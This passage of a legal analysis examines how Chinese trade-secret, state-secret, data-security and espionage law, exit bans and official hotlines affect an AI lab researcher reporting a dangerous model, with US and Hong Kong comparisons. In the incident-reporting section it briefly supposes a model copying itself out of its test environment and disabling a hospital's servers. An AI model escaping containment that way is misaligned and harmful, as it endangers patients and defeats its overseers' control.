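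In a civil suit, the court decides whether the whistleblower violated the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. China IPR argues that a departmental rule cannot expand that statute's scope, especially in civil or criminal litigation. The same principle applies to an exception that reduces liability, so SAMR cannot use a rule to remove a claim that the statute gives the lab.

The researcher could argue that Article 15(4) merely explains what the statute already means. The statute exists to prevent unfair competition, and telling a regulator about a dangerous model gives no competitor an advantage. Chinese courts may use a departmental rule in their reasoning, but they cannot base a civil judgment on it alone. A judge could therefore accept her argument, but does not have to. If she loses, the court can award up to 5 million yuan in damages without exact proof of loss.

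In June 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued a draft interpretation that would have given full immunity to people who disclosed trade secrets to government or judicial authorities to report a crime, according to Porter Wright's *China's Supreme People's Court issues draft judicial interpretation on trade secrets* (2020). Unlike a departmental rule, that clause would have bound civil courts. The final interpretation, which took effect three months later, appears to have dropped it. Its article on non-infringing acts mentions only independent development and reverse engineering.

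If the researcher reports a suspected crime, she needs Article 15(4) less, because she can rely on the Criminal Procedure Law instead. The exception matters most when a model is dangerous but legal to release, which is also when the weakness of a departmental rule would hurt her most.

### Criminal liability at home and abroad

Article 219 of the Criminal Law punishes serious infringements of trade secrets with up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones with three to ten years. It covers employees who disclose a secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Under the top court's interpretation, losses of 300,000 yuan are enough to make a case serious.

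The lab would struggle to prove such a loss from a report to a Chinese regulator. The secret loses little commercial value if officials keep it confidential, as the Provisions require market regulators to do with secrets they learn during investigations. If the regulator took the model off the market, the lab might lose millions, but because the model was dangerous, not because a rival used the secret. Publishing the secret, by contrast, makes it known to everyone, so a court can base the loss on its full commercial value.

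Article 219-1, in force since March 2021, covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully supplies trade secrets for an institution, organisation or person outside the border. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or at least five in serious cases. Prosecutors do not have to prove a minimum loss. The researcher could therefore commit this crime by sending detailed test results to a foreign safety institute or newspaper, even if the recipient never used or published them.

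"Outside the border" normally includes Hong Kong, so Hong Kong authorities might not count as domestic recipients for an employee of Z.ai, which trades there.

SAMR cannot exempt conduct from either crime, but a defence lawyer could use Article 15(4) to argue that a researcher's report to a Chinese authority was lawful and therefore breached no duty. Prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge someone for conduct that a national agency describes as generally permitted. A researcher who reported to a foreign recipient could not make that argument.

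The Criminal Law has its own general necessity defence in Article 21. It excuses harm that someone causes to protect the public or other people from a present danger when there is no other way. It could apply if an attack using the model were already under way and only people abroad could stop it. The defence would be much weaker if the model were merely capable of such attacks and the researcher had not yet tried reporting to a Chinese authority.

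### The American immunity

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides the equivalent protection. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents that they file under seal.

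The American immunity gives an employee much more certainty because it binds the courts that would hear a claim. It also lets her show the evidence to her own lawyer before deciding whether to report, which Article 15(4) does not cover. However, the American rule is narrower in the purposes it allows. It requires a suspected violation of law, whereas the Chinese exception allows the public interest as a ground. Neither rule protects disclosure to the press, and the American act expressly leaves people liable for obtaining material through unlawful access.

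American employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in any contract that governs confidential information. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees. This duty resembles the contract duty in SAMR's 2020 draft, but only the American act sets a consequence for ignoring it.

A Chinese lab could voluntarily put such a notice in its contracts, but giving the researcher permission to report would help her more. Article 12 of the Provisions and Article 219 of the Criminal Law both concern disclosures that breach a duty of confidentiality or the owner's requirements, and a report the lab has allowed breaches neither. The lab's permission would therefore protect her in civil and criminal courts, where Article 15(4) might not.

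A permission limited to authorities that handle reports confidentially should not weaken the lab's claim to have kept the results secret, because Article 9 requires only reasonable measures. Permission to give the full results to newspapers would be much harder to reconcile with that requirement.

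## State secrets, data-security and counter-espionage law

A lab can let its staff disclose its own trade secrets, but it cannot release them from duties they owe to the state. China's main statute on official secrets is the State Secrets Law. The legislature's Standing Committee revised it in February 2024 after two readings instead of the usual three, as WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes. The revised law took effect on 1 May 2024, and the State Council's revised Implementing Regulations, which fill in the details, followed on 1 September.

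The Beijing researcher's test results are probably not a state secret. It is less clear whether she could safely send them abroad, because other security laws also cover unclassified information.

### How information becomes a state secret

Under China's state secrets law, information is a state secret if it concerns national security or interests, its release could harm them, and someone with the legal power to classify it has done so. Article 13 lists the fields this can involve, including defence, foreign affairs, economic development, criminal investigations, and science and technology. AI research can therefore be a state secret.

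Chinese law has three levels of state secrets. The English names below come from LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

| Level | Harm that a leak would cause | Who can classify | Normal maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | Central and provincial state bodies, and organisations they authorise | 30 years |
| Secret | Serious | The same, plus state bodies of prefecture-level cities and organisations they authorise | 20 years |
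| Confidential | Some | The same as for "secret" | 10 years |

The person handling the information proposes a secrecy level and period, and a list of people who may know it. The head of the organisation, or an officer the head has chosen, then approves the proposal. The organisation must mark classified documents and may not put a secrecy mark on anything else.

A private lab cannot classify information unless a state body has authorised it in writing. Managers at the researcher's lab therefore cannot make an embarrassing test result a state secret by stamping the file. The regulations also forbid classifying anything the law requires to be public, and officials can face discipline if wrongful classification has serious consequences.

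If an organisation that handles state secrets thinks new information should be secret but no official list covers it, the organisation must protect the information provisionally and report it within 10 working days. The secrecy authority then has another 10 working days to decide. Staff must treat the information as secret during this period of about four weeks, even if the authority later decides that it isn't.

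State bodies and organisations that handle secrets can object to a classification, but the regulations provide no such procedure for individual employees. If officials classified a lab's test results to spare the lab embarrassment, a researcher there could not use this procedure to challenge the classification.

### Duties on companies and staff

Everyone in China has to keep state secrets, but companies that do classified work must meet extra requirements. Such a company must normally have existed for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leaks in the past year. It must put someone in charge of secrecy and, with some exceptions, use only Chinese nationals for the work. The state body that hires it must sign a secrecy agreement with it. Some work, such as weapons research or building classified computer systems, also requires a special licence.

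Employees with access to secrets go through vetting and training and sign a pledge. They need official approval to travel abroad. After they leave the job, rules restrict which jobs they may take and whether they may go abroad during a cooling-off period, whose length the law does not fix. They must still keep the secrets after that period ends. Employees are entitled to compensation if their rights suffer because of secrecy.

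State secrets law complicates internal reporting. It forbids people to discuss state secrets in private communications or send them over the internet without approved protection, and it restricts knowledge of each secret to people who need it for their work. An engineer on a classified project could not describe it to an ordinary hotline, and the lab's compliance officer might not be entitled to hear about it. A lab with classified projects would need a separate channel with cleared staff for those projects, while employees on other projects could keep using the ordinary one.

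Under the secrecy rules, a citizen who discovers a leak must report it, the state rewards prompt reports, and the secrecy authorities must protect the rights of people who report violations. A researcher who reported a colleague for leaking a classified file would therefore have clearer protection than one who reported a dangerous model.

### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a weaker category called work secrets. Under Article 64, these are matters that state bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in their official work, and that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked.

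Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not define the category clearly. The Implementing Regulations leave it to central state bodies to draw up lists for their own sectors. If a leak is serious, the managers and staff responsible face discipline.

Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision was not meant to increase the risks for business. That seems right for a lab with no official work. But a lab may hold a ministry's internal comments on the lab's model, or an unpublished draft rule that officials sent it for advice, and those could be the ministry's work secrets. A researcher making a public statement would be safer describing the lab's tests and leaving out the ministry's papers.

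### When test results could be state secrets

Most safety tests on a commercial model have no obvious connection to state secrets. The lab pays for them, writes the questions and keeps the answers, and no state body classifies any of it. This changes when the state commissions the work or supplies secret material.

| Situation | Are the results a state secret? |
|---|---|
| A lab tests its own public chatbot for dangerous capabilities | Ordinarily not |
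| The army hires the lab to adapt a model and classifies the tests | Yes |
| The lab tests the model against classified details of a real power grid | Yes, to the extent that the results reveal those details |
| A state security agency tests the model and shares its findings with the lab | Yes, if the agency has classified them |
| The lab sends its ordinary test results to a civilian ministry | Not because of the transfer alone, though the ministry's assessment could be secret |

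The power-grid example involves derived classification. Under the regulations, a document that summarises, combines or spells out an existing state secret takes on that secret's level, even if the lab has no power to classify information itself.

A lab sometimes sells almost the same model to the public and to the army. A weakness in the public version does not become secret just because the army's version shares it. But an engineer who has worked on both may find it hard to separate what she learned from each. The lab could help by telling staff exactly which projects are classified.

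The lack of a secrecy mark is good evidence that a document is not a state secret, but it is not a complete defence. Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, someone who supplies unmarked information abroad can still be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests.

### Important data and export controls

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies whether or not information is marked secret. It defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", according to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The lab's test logs are therefore data, whether electronic or printed.

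The strictest rules apply to important data and core data. Important data is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security or the public interest, and government departments and regions draw up catalogues of it. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and has even tighter controls. A company that handles important data must make someone responsible for it and regularly send risk assessments to the authorities.

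Companies generally need a government security assessment before they send important data abroad. In serious cases, staff directly responsible for an unlawful transfer can be fined up to 1 million yuan. But under a 2024 rule from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a company need not treat data as important for this assessment unless the authorities have told it to or publicly listed the data. Until then, results from an ordinary chatbot would usually not need an assessment under this requirement.

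Article 25 of the law also allows export controls on data. China has restricted exports of some AI technologies since 2020, so the content of a report matters. Model weights, test software or a detailed method for drawing out the dangerous behaviour might be usable technology, but the statement that a model helped a tester break into a computer is not. The researcher could reduce her risk by leaving out the weights, software and detailed method.

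### Does Article 36 cover a foreign AI safety institute?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) points out that this binds multinational companies in China as well as Chinese ones.

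Article 36 does not cover every foreign state institution, and it probably doesn't cover a report to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a research body within a government department and cannot prosecute anyone, impose fines or decide disputes.

Whether Article 36 applies depends on who receives the data. The EU's AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, and California's attorney general enforces SB 53. Both would probably count as law enforcement agencies, because the Chinese term usually includes agencies that impose administrative penalties. A research institute could pass the data on to an enforcement agency. Article 36 does not mention such transfers, but if the researcher had arranged one, officials could argue that the institute was only an intermediary.

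A voluntary report to California's attorney general would probably need approval under Article 36, even if no foreign body had asked for the data. The article's first sentence concerns foreign requests, but its second sentence, which contains the ban, does not mention them. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), three lawyers at a Chinese firm, read it as an explicit ban on providing data without approval. This is the better reading, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by handing over its files before anyone requested them.

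Describing the results from memory might avoid the ban, since a memory is not a stored record. But the researcher would be relying on a fine distinction, especially if she wrote down exact scores. The ban would clearly cover sending a copy of the lab's files.

Approval would also be hard to get. Gibson Dunn (2021) observed when the law was passed that it does not specify which authority can grant approval. To apply, the researcher would first have to tell Chinese officials what she wanted to report.

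A breach normally carries a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. Staff directly responsible face smaller fines, up to 500,000 yuan. The law does not specify which scale applies to an employee who acts against her employer's wishes.

Article 36 thus leaves room for a report to a foreign research institute. The laws on intelligence and espionage could still apply, as could the crime of supplying trade secrets abroad if the lab had not agreed to the disclosure.

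### Intelligence and espionage

Article 111 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence for an institution, organisation or person outside the border. The recipient can be a foreign newspaper or safety institute as well as a spy agency. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, with up to five years for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty in the most extreme cases.

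The word "intelligence" makes the article much broader than the State Secrets Law, because it covers matters that nobody has classified. The Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation defines intelligence as matters concerning national security and interests that are not yet public or that, under the rules, should not be public.

Suppose the lab's tests show that a widely used Chinese model will help attackers shut down power stations. The result is unpublished and plainly bears on national security, so a prosecutor could call it intelligence. The researcher could reply that she wanted to prevent an attack and that a warning about a commercial product does not harm the country. The definition does not settle who is right. A finding that the model gives poor medical advice would be much harder to describe as intelligence.

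After a suspected leak, the courts and other authorities handling the case ask the national or provincial secrecy administration whether the material was a state secret or intelligence. The Implementing Regulations normally allow 30 days for a reply. A researcher has no similar procedure for checking material before she sends it.

The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law broadened one kind of espionage, which already covered state secrets and intelligence, to include "other documents, data, materials or items" concerning national security and interests. People in China can commit this kind of espionage by colluding with a foreign organisation to obtain or unlawfully supply such material, even if the organisation is not a spy agency. If the conduct is not serious enough to be a crime, the state security authorities can detain someone for up to 15 days and fine them up to 50,000 yuan,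 or more if they profited.

A researcher who sent one unsolicited warning to a foreign institute could argue that she had not colluded with anyone. Her position would be worse if the institute replied with a list of files it wanted and she collected them, or if it paid her.

Courts have applied Article 111 to people who were not spies in the ordinary sense. In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing an overseas website his notes on an official instruction to the press. An editor had summarised the instruction aloud at a staff meeting, and Shi was convicted even though he sent only his notes, not the document. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years over a database of Chinese oil wells that he had arranged for his employer to buy. His supporters said officials had classified the database only after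 the sale.

Neither case involved AI, and the information came from the government or a state-owned industry, not a private company's safety tests. The cases are better evidence of how harsh the penalties can be than of how likely prosecutors are to charge an AI researcher. No Chinese AI employee is publicly known to have been convicted under these laws for reporting a safety concern. This is only weak reassurance, because few employees may have reported one and courts hear cases involving state secrets in private.

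### The missing public-interest exception

Mainland law has no general public-interest defence for disclosing a state secret. There is none in the State Secrets Law or its regulations, the Data Security Law, the Counter-Espionage Law or Article 111 of the Criminal Law. The closest provision is Article 4 of the State Secrets Law, under which matters that the law requires to be public must be made public. This would help a researcher whose lab had a legal duty to publish its results, but not one who merely thought that people ought to know. The Criminal Law's necessity defence would be as hard to use here as in a trade-secret case.

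Hong Kong has a narrow exception. Its Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, in force since 23 March 2024, also treats some scientific and technological information as state secrets. But a person accused of unlawfully disclosing one has a defence if three conditions hold:

- The purpose was to reveal a serious threat to public order, safety or health, or a serious failure in the government's ability to perform its lawful functions.
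- The person disclosed no more than necessary.
- The public interest in disclosure manifestly outweighed the public interest in secrecy.

Suppose an engineer in Hong Kong learned from classified tests that a model already running hospital equipment could disable the equipment. She could plausibly meet the first condition. She would still have to leave out technical details the warning did not need. The word "manifestly" also means a slight balance in favour of disclosure is not enough, and a court might ask why she had not gone to the authorities first.

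The defence would not protect the researcher in Beijing from a mainland prosecution, even if she sent her report to a Hong Kong newspaper, and Z.ai's Hong Kong listing does not change this. But the ordinance shows that a Chinese jurisdiction can include a public-interest defence in a strict secrecy law.

### Travel limits on AI staff

Some AI staff may also find it hard to leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, companies were asking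 senior researchers to surrender their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. The Information had already reported passport limits at DeepSeek in March 2025.

In late September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the controls had widened. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips, according to a summary of the report by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) adds that the list of people affected will probably grow, and that it is unclear whether every specialist's family faces the same rule.

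Most of these stories repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so their number adds little to the evidence, and there is no published rule to check them against. They are still plausible, because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, as 吳 notes. The reports concern leading specialists and executives, so they don't show that an ordinary engineer at DeepSeek needs permission to travel on holiday.

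State Council Order 841, a published regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026, gives the government a separate power to impose exit bans. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) provides the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other national departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if she has violated rules on export controls, technology transfers or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for these bans. The authorities must normally explain the ban and how to challenge it, but they need not tell her anything if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

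Commentators disagree on how far this power extends. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, thinks it allows a ban whenever someone may endanger national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, argue that it requires an actual violation and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The wording of the law supports Song and Guan, because it requires both a violation and a possible danger. The provision therefore does not explain a general approval rule for AI staff, let alone one for their children.

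The limits may be looser in practice than in the text. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Song and Guan advise AI research staff to take particular care, and warn that a conversation or a portable device could be enough to transfer controlled technology. The researcher could therefore create a risk by explaining her test methods to a foreign institute at a conference.

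Authorities have other grounds for exit bans. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and the Counter-Espionage Law allows the state security ministry to bar citizens from leaving China for a set period if they might seriously harm national security or interests once abroad.

The best-known individual case in AI concerns the sale of Manus to Meta. In March 2026, according to reports that CISTEC cites, the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China while they examined the sale. China later forced Meta to undo the $2 billion deal. None of the reports on Manus or the wider controls describes a travel limit as punishment for whistleblowing.

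The travel limits could still discourage whistleblowers. An employee might be unable to leave the country before speaking out, and an employer that held her passport would have another way to pressure her. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully. A lab could promise never to keep an employee's passport or block a trip because she had made a report, and could list both as examples of banned retaliation, but it could not guarantee that the government would let her travel.

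### Which criteria these laws limit

These laws limit, to some degree, all four sub-indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that concern information leaving the company. The table separates what the law clearly forbids from what employees may avoid because they cannot tell where the limits are.

| Sub-indicator | What the law forbids | What vagueness discourages | What a lab could still promise |
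|---|---|---|---|
| A right to make external reports | Giving state secrets to officials not entitled to receive them, or mainland data to foreign enforcement bodies without approval | Reports to Chinese authorities by staff unsure whether their project is classified | Freedom to report unclassified matters to Chinese authorities, and a cleared channel for the rest |
| Protection for disclosure to the media | Giving state secrets to any journalist, or intelligence to foreign media | Interviews about a model's dangers, especially with foreign reporters | No retaliation for disclosures that avoid classified and other legally restricted material |
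| A statement that confidentiality clauses cannot prevent safety reports | Using a contract to waive state secrecy | Any report, if the contract has a broad exclusion for "sensitive" information | An exception that covers everything except material the law requires staff to protect |
| Protection for reports to regulators and outside AI safety bodies | Sending state secrets, intelligence or controlled technology abroad | Contact with foreign institutes, even about ordinary test results | Reports to Chinese regulators and Chinese safety bodies, and lawful reports to foreign ones |

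The legal bans are narrowest for reports to Chinese authorities about an ordinary commercial model, and a lab could promise to protect almost all such reports. The bans are broadest for reports made abroad, and a lab's promise could not prevent prosecution for those.

A lab can reduce some of the uncertainty itself, because it knows which of its contracts involve classified work and whether officials have told it that any of its data is "important data". If it gave staff a list of these contracts and data, and a cleared person to ask about borderline cases, the researcher could find out that her chatbot tests were not on the list. The lab cannot be as confident about what a court would call intelligence, so a policy that promised complete safety for reports to foreign institutes would mislead staff.

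## Official channels for reporting an AI company in China

Chinese authorities are the safest recipients outside the company for a report about an ordinary AI model, but none has a channel specifically for AI company employees. An employee has to choose among general channels that regulators set up for other problems.

| Channel | What it covers | Named or anonymous | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
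| Cyberspace Administration, 12377 | Unlawful online content and, since June 2026, 14 kinds of AI problem | The notice on AI reports does not specify | Confidentiality if the report concerns a danger to cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity incidents, 12387 | Incidents that have already harmed networks, systems or data | The incident rules do not specify | No protection or reward in the incident rules |
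| Market regulators, 12315 | Product quality, false advertising, unfair competition | Either | Confidentiality, and up to 1 million yuan for major violations |
| Labour authorities, 12333 | Pay, hours, contracts, social insurance | Either | Confidentiality, a possible reward, and an order against retaliation |
| Science-ethics committees | Ethical problems in research, including AI research | The ethics rules do not specify | Help with investigating the complaint |
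| China Securities Regulatory Commission | Securities and futures violations | Either | Confidentiality and a possible reward |
| State security authorities, 12339 | Espionage and other acts that endanger national security | Either | Confidentiality, protection from physical danger, and a possible reward |

If an employee reports a suspected crime to the police, prosecutors or courts, Article 111 of the Criminal Procedure Law requires them to keep her name secret if she wishes and to protect her and her close relatives.

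### The Cyberspace Administration's AI section

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set up its reporting centre in 2014. According to China Media Project's *Empowering China's Digital Informants* (2022), the centre's purpose is to use monitoring by the public to make websites follow the Party-state's rules on information.

In April 2026 the regulator began a four-month campaign against AI-made disinformation and low-grade content. The campaign also covered the registration and safety review of large models, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In June the reporting centre opened a section for AI. Its notice, *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026), lists 14 kinds of problem. Half of them mainly concern content, such as false information, impersonation and harm to minors. The others concern AI services:

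- models that a company has not registered
- weak safety measures and content filters on AI platforms
- unsafe training data
- data poisoning, which means planting bad data to corrupt a model
- missing labels on AI-generated content
- illegal uses of AI
- poor safety management of open-source models

Employees are better placed than users to notice some of these problems. A user can see that a label is missing, but rarely knows what went into the training data or which checks a lab skipped. The researcher in Beijing could report her lab under the category of weak platform safety. If the lab had published the model's weights, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud do, she could also use the open-source category. MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026), an English summary of the notice, mentions labels, deepfakes and training data but neither category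 she would need.

However, the notice addresses internet users and does not mention employees, confidentiality, retaliation or rewards. Enforcement has also concentrated on what officials can see online. In the first phase of the campaign, the regulator dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of unlawful information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) identifies the labelling of AI-generated content as one of the main drivers of enforcement.

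### The reporting articles of the generative-AI rules

Three articles of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI deal with reports, and none mentions employees. Article 14 requires the company to tell the authorities about unlawful content and illegal use of its service. Article 15 requires it to give the public a convenient way to complain, publish its procedure and deadlines for handling complaints, and tell people the result. Article 18 gives users the right to report a service to the authorities if it breaks a law, a State Council regulation or the Measures.

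The Measures define a user as anyone who uses a service to generate content. The researcher could therefore qualify by using her lab's chatbot at home. She would gain little, because Article 18 covers only breaches of the rules and does not restrain her employer.

The Measures also start to apply too late for many safety concerns. Article 2 excludes models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) point out in *平衡与发展* that the regulator added this exclusion after public comments on its first draft, and they welcome it because it makes compliance much easier during development. But a researcher who finds a dangerous capability before release, or in a model used only internally, has no breach of the Measures to report.

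Article 15 is more useful as a precedent. It already requires every company with a public chatbot in China to run a complaints channel with a published procedure and deadlines. FLI looks for much the same features in a whistleblowing policy, so a lab could build a staff channel on its existing system.

Later AI rules have not filled the gap for insiders. Measures on AI that imitates human personality took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that offer the public emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a clause on AI that gives employees no new rights. According to CISTEC, the clause commits the state to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision.

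### The right to report dangers to cybersecurity

An older provision of the Cybersecurity Law may help the researcher more than any of the AI rules. Article 14 of the original text (translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2016) gives everyone the right to tell the internet regulator, the telecoms authorities or the police about conduct that endangers cybersecurity. The authority that receives the report must promptly deal with it or pass it to one that can, keep the reporter's information confidential, and protect her lawful rights and interests.

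The article refers to conduct that endangers cybersecurity, not only to conduct that breaks a rule. The researcher could therefore argue that it covers her lab's release of a model that can help people carry out cyberattacks, even if the release was lawful. Officials might answer that the danger comes from the attackers, but her argument is still reasonable, and it rests on a law rather than a departmental rule. It would not work for a model whose main danger was, for example, helping people make a pathogen.

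Even if she is right, she has little protection. The authorities owe her confidentiality, but the article does not forbid her employer to dismiss her and sets no penalty for it.

The rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, are less useful to her because they mainly oblige companies to report their own incidents. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) explains that a company must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels, normally within four hours, or within one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. Individuals may report too, and the regulator's answers to journalists list six ways to do so, including the 12387 hotline, a website and email.

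Section 12 of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, in China Law Library's English translation, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. Failed safety tests do not meet this definition because the harm must already have happened. If the model had copied itself out of the test environment and disabled a hospital's servers, the researcher could call the hotline herself to report it, but the incident rules contain no provision on her identity or her job.

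### Science-ethics committees

The ethics rules apply at an earlier stage than the Interim Measures because they cover research. In 2023, the science ministry and other agencies issued trial measures on science-ethics review. These require institutions that work on AI, including companies, to set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, some of them from outside the institution. Its duties include accepting complaints about ethical problems and helping to investigate them.

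This is the closest Chinese rules come to requiring an internal channel for AI safety concerns. If the researcher's lab has such a committee, she could take the suppressed results to it without disclosing secrets to outsiders. But the lab appoints the committee's members, and the managers who withheld the results may have chosen them. It is also unclear whether every test for dangerous capabilities counts as ethically sensitive. The measures require extra expert review for some AI research, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk. A general chatbot could fall into the first category, though for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks.

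In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft ethics rules for AI, which kept the ethics committees and added outside service centres. A lab could easily add a proper whistleblowing procedure to its ethics committee, because the committee already has to accept complaints.

### Market regulators, labour authorities and state security

The researcher could report the lab to market regulators for false promotion under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law if it had lied to its customers, for example by advertising that the model had passed every safety test. She would have a much weaker case if the lab had merely kept quiet about the failures.

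The market regulators' 2021 reward scheme pays individuals up to 1 million yuan for reporting major violations, according to CMS's *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026). These include serious quality and safety offences involving food, drugs or industrial products, offences that create regional or systemic risks, and offences that lead to criminal prosecution. A dangerous model could plausibly create a systemic risk, but a report about it would qualify only if the lab had also broken a law. According to Woo and Yu's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors* (2025), the reporter must also name a specific offender and supply key evidence that the regulator did not already have. The regulator pays only after it has proved and punished the violation.

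The researcher might turn to the labour authorities if her lab punished her for complaining about overtime or an unlawful contract, but they cannot judge whether a model is safe. They can order an employer to stop retaliating. An employer that ignores the order faces a fine of 2,000 to 20,000 yuan, according to CMS. The maximum is a fifth of the researcher's monthly pay, so it would hardly deter a well-funded lab.

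The state security hotline offers the strongest personal protection. The Ministry of State Security's 2022 rules bar officials from revealing a reporter's identity without her consent and allow her to ask for protection if she or a close relative is in danger. Rewards range from under 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable reports. An anonymous reporter can claim a reward by supplying information that identifies her as the source.

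This channel suits an engineer who discovers that a foreign agency is stealing the lab's model weights, but not one who thinks her managers released a model too early, unless the release threatens national security. It can also be used against whistleblowers. A colleague who saw a researcher emailing test results to a foreign safety institute could report her and receive a reward.

### Sectors that reward and protect insiders

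Chinese regulators know that insiders can be valuable, and in some industries they recruit them openly. The table compares three sectors.

| Sector | Who can qualify | Reward | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medical devices | Named insiders: current staff, staff who left within the past year, temporary contractors and suppliers involved in the problem | Only after officials have proved and punished the violation | For drugs, a legal ban on dismissing staff who report their employer |
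| Securities and futures | Insiders and members of the public | Up to 1 million yuan in the September 2025 draft | Confidentiality |
| Work safety | Anyone, with higher rewards for a company's own staff | Normally 15% of the fine, from 3,000 to 300,000 yuan | A legal ban on cutting the pay of staff who report safety problems, or dismissing them |

The drug regulator and two other agencies announced the scheme for drugs and medical devices on 29 May 2025, and it took effect the same day. It accepts only named reports, and Woo and Yu suggest this is because the regulators want credible inside information in a technical field. The same reasoning would apply to AI, where an outsider usually cannot judge a test result without knowing how the lab ran the test.

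The securities regulator has moved towards rewarding anonymous whistleblowers. Its 2020 rules excluded them from rewards, but the September 2025 draft let them qualify if they revealed their identity when the authorities asked. The final provisions took effect on 30 December 2025, and officials are using them. In September 2026 the regulator planned to reward the whistleblowers behind 17 case leads, according to China.com.cn's *中国证监会拟对十七起案件线索的“吹哨人”给予奖励* (2026).

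Work safety is the most useful comparison for AI. Under the Work Safety Law, anyone may report a hidden danger, and the official definition includes some dangers that break no rules. Article 54 forbids employers to cut an employee's pay or end her contract because she criticised or reported safety problems at the company. A chemical engineer who reports a faulty valve before it explodes therefore has most of the rights that the researcher lacks. The researcher cannot rely on this law because it covers accidents in a company's own operations, not what strangers later do with its product.

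Beijing may soon extend its rewards for insiders. In July 2026 the city's market regulator published a draft that encourages them to report serious violations and major risks under their own names, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *北京鼓励企业内部人员监督举报* (2026). The draft covers food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics, industrial products and certain equipment and online platforms, but not AI. In the top category the reward is 5% of the fines and confiscated income, with a minimum of 5,000 yuan and a maximum of 1 million, and insiders can receive 10% more.

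Such rewards depend on the size of the penalty. If the scheme covered AI and the regulator fined the researcher's lab 100,000 yuan, she would receive at most 5,500 yuan. She would receive the maximum reward only if the penalty reached about 18 million yuan. The draft also excludes anyone with a legal duty to report the matter, which might rule out a lab's own safety or compliance officer.

Some AI employees work in a covered sector. In China, software that uses AI to diagnose disease from medical scans generally counts as a medical device, so an engineer who reported that her company had hidden failed tests of such software could qualify for a reward. The researcher could not, because the report would be about hidden tests of a chatbot.

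### The researcher's report, from filing to outcome

The most plausible channel for the researcher is 12377, because the regulator that runs it also supervises public chatbots.

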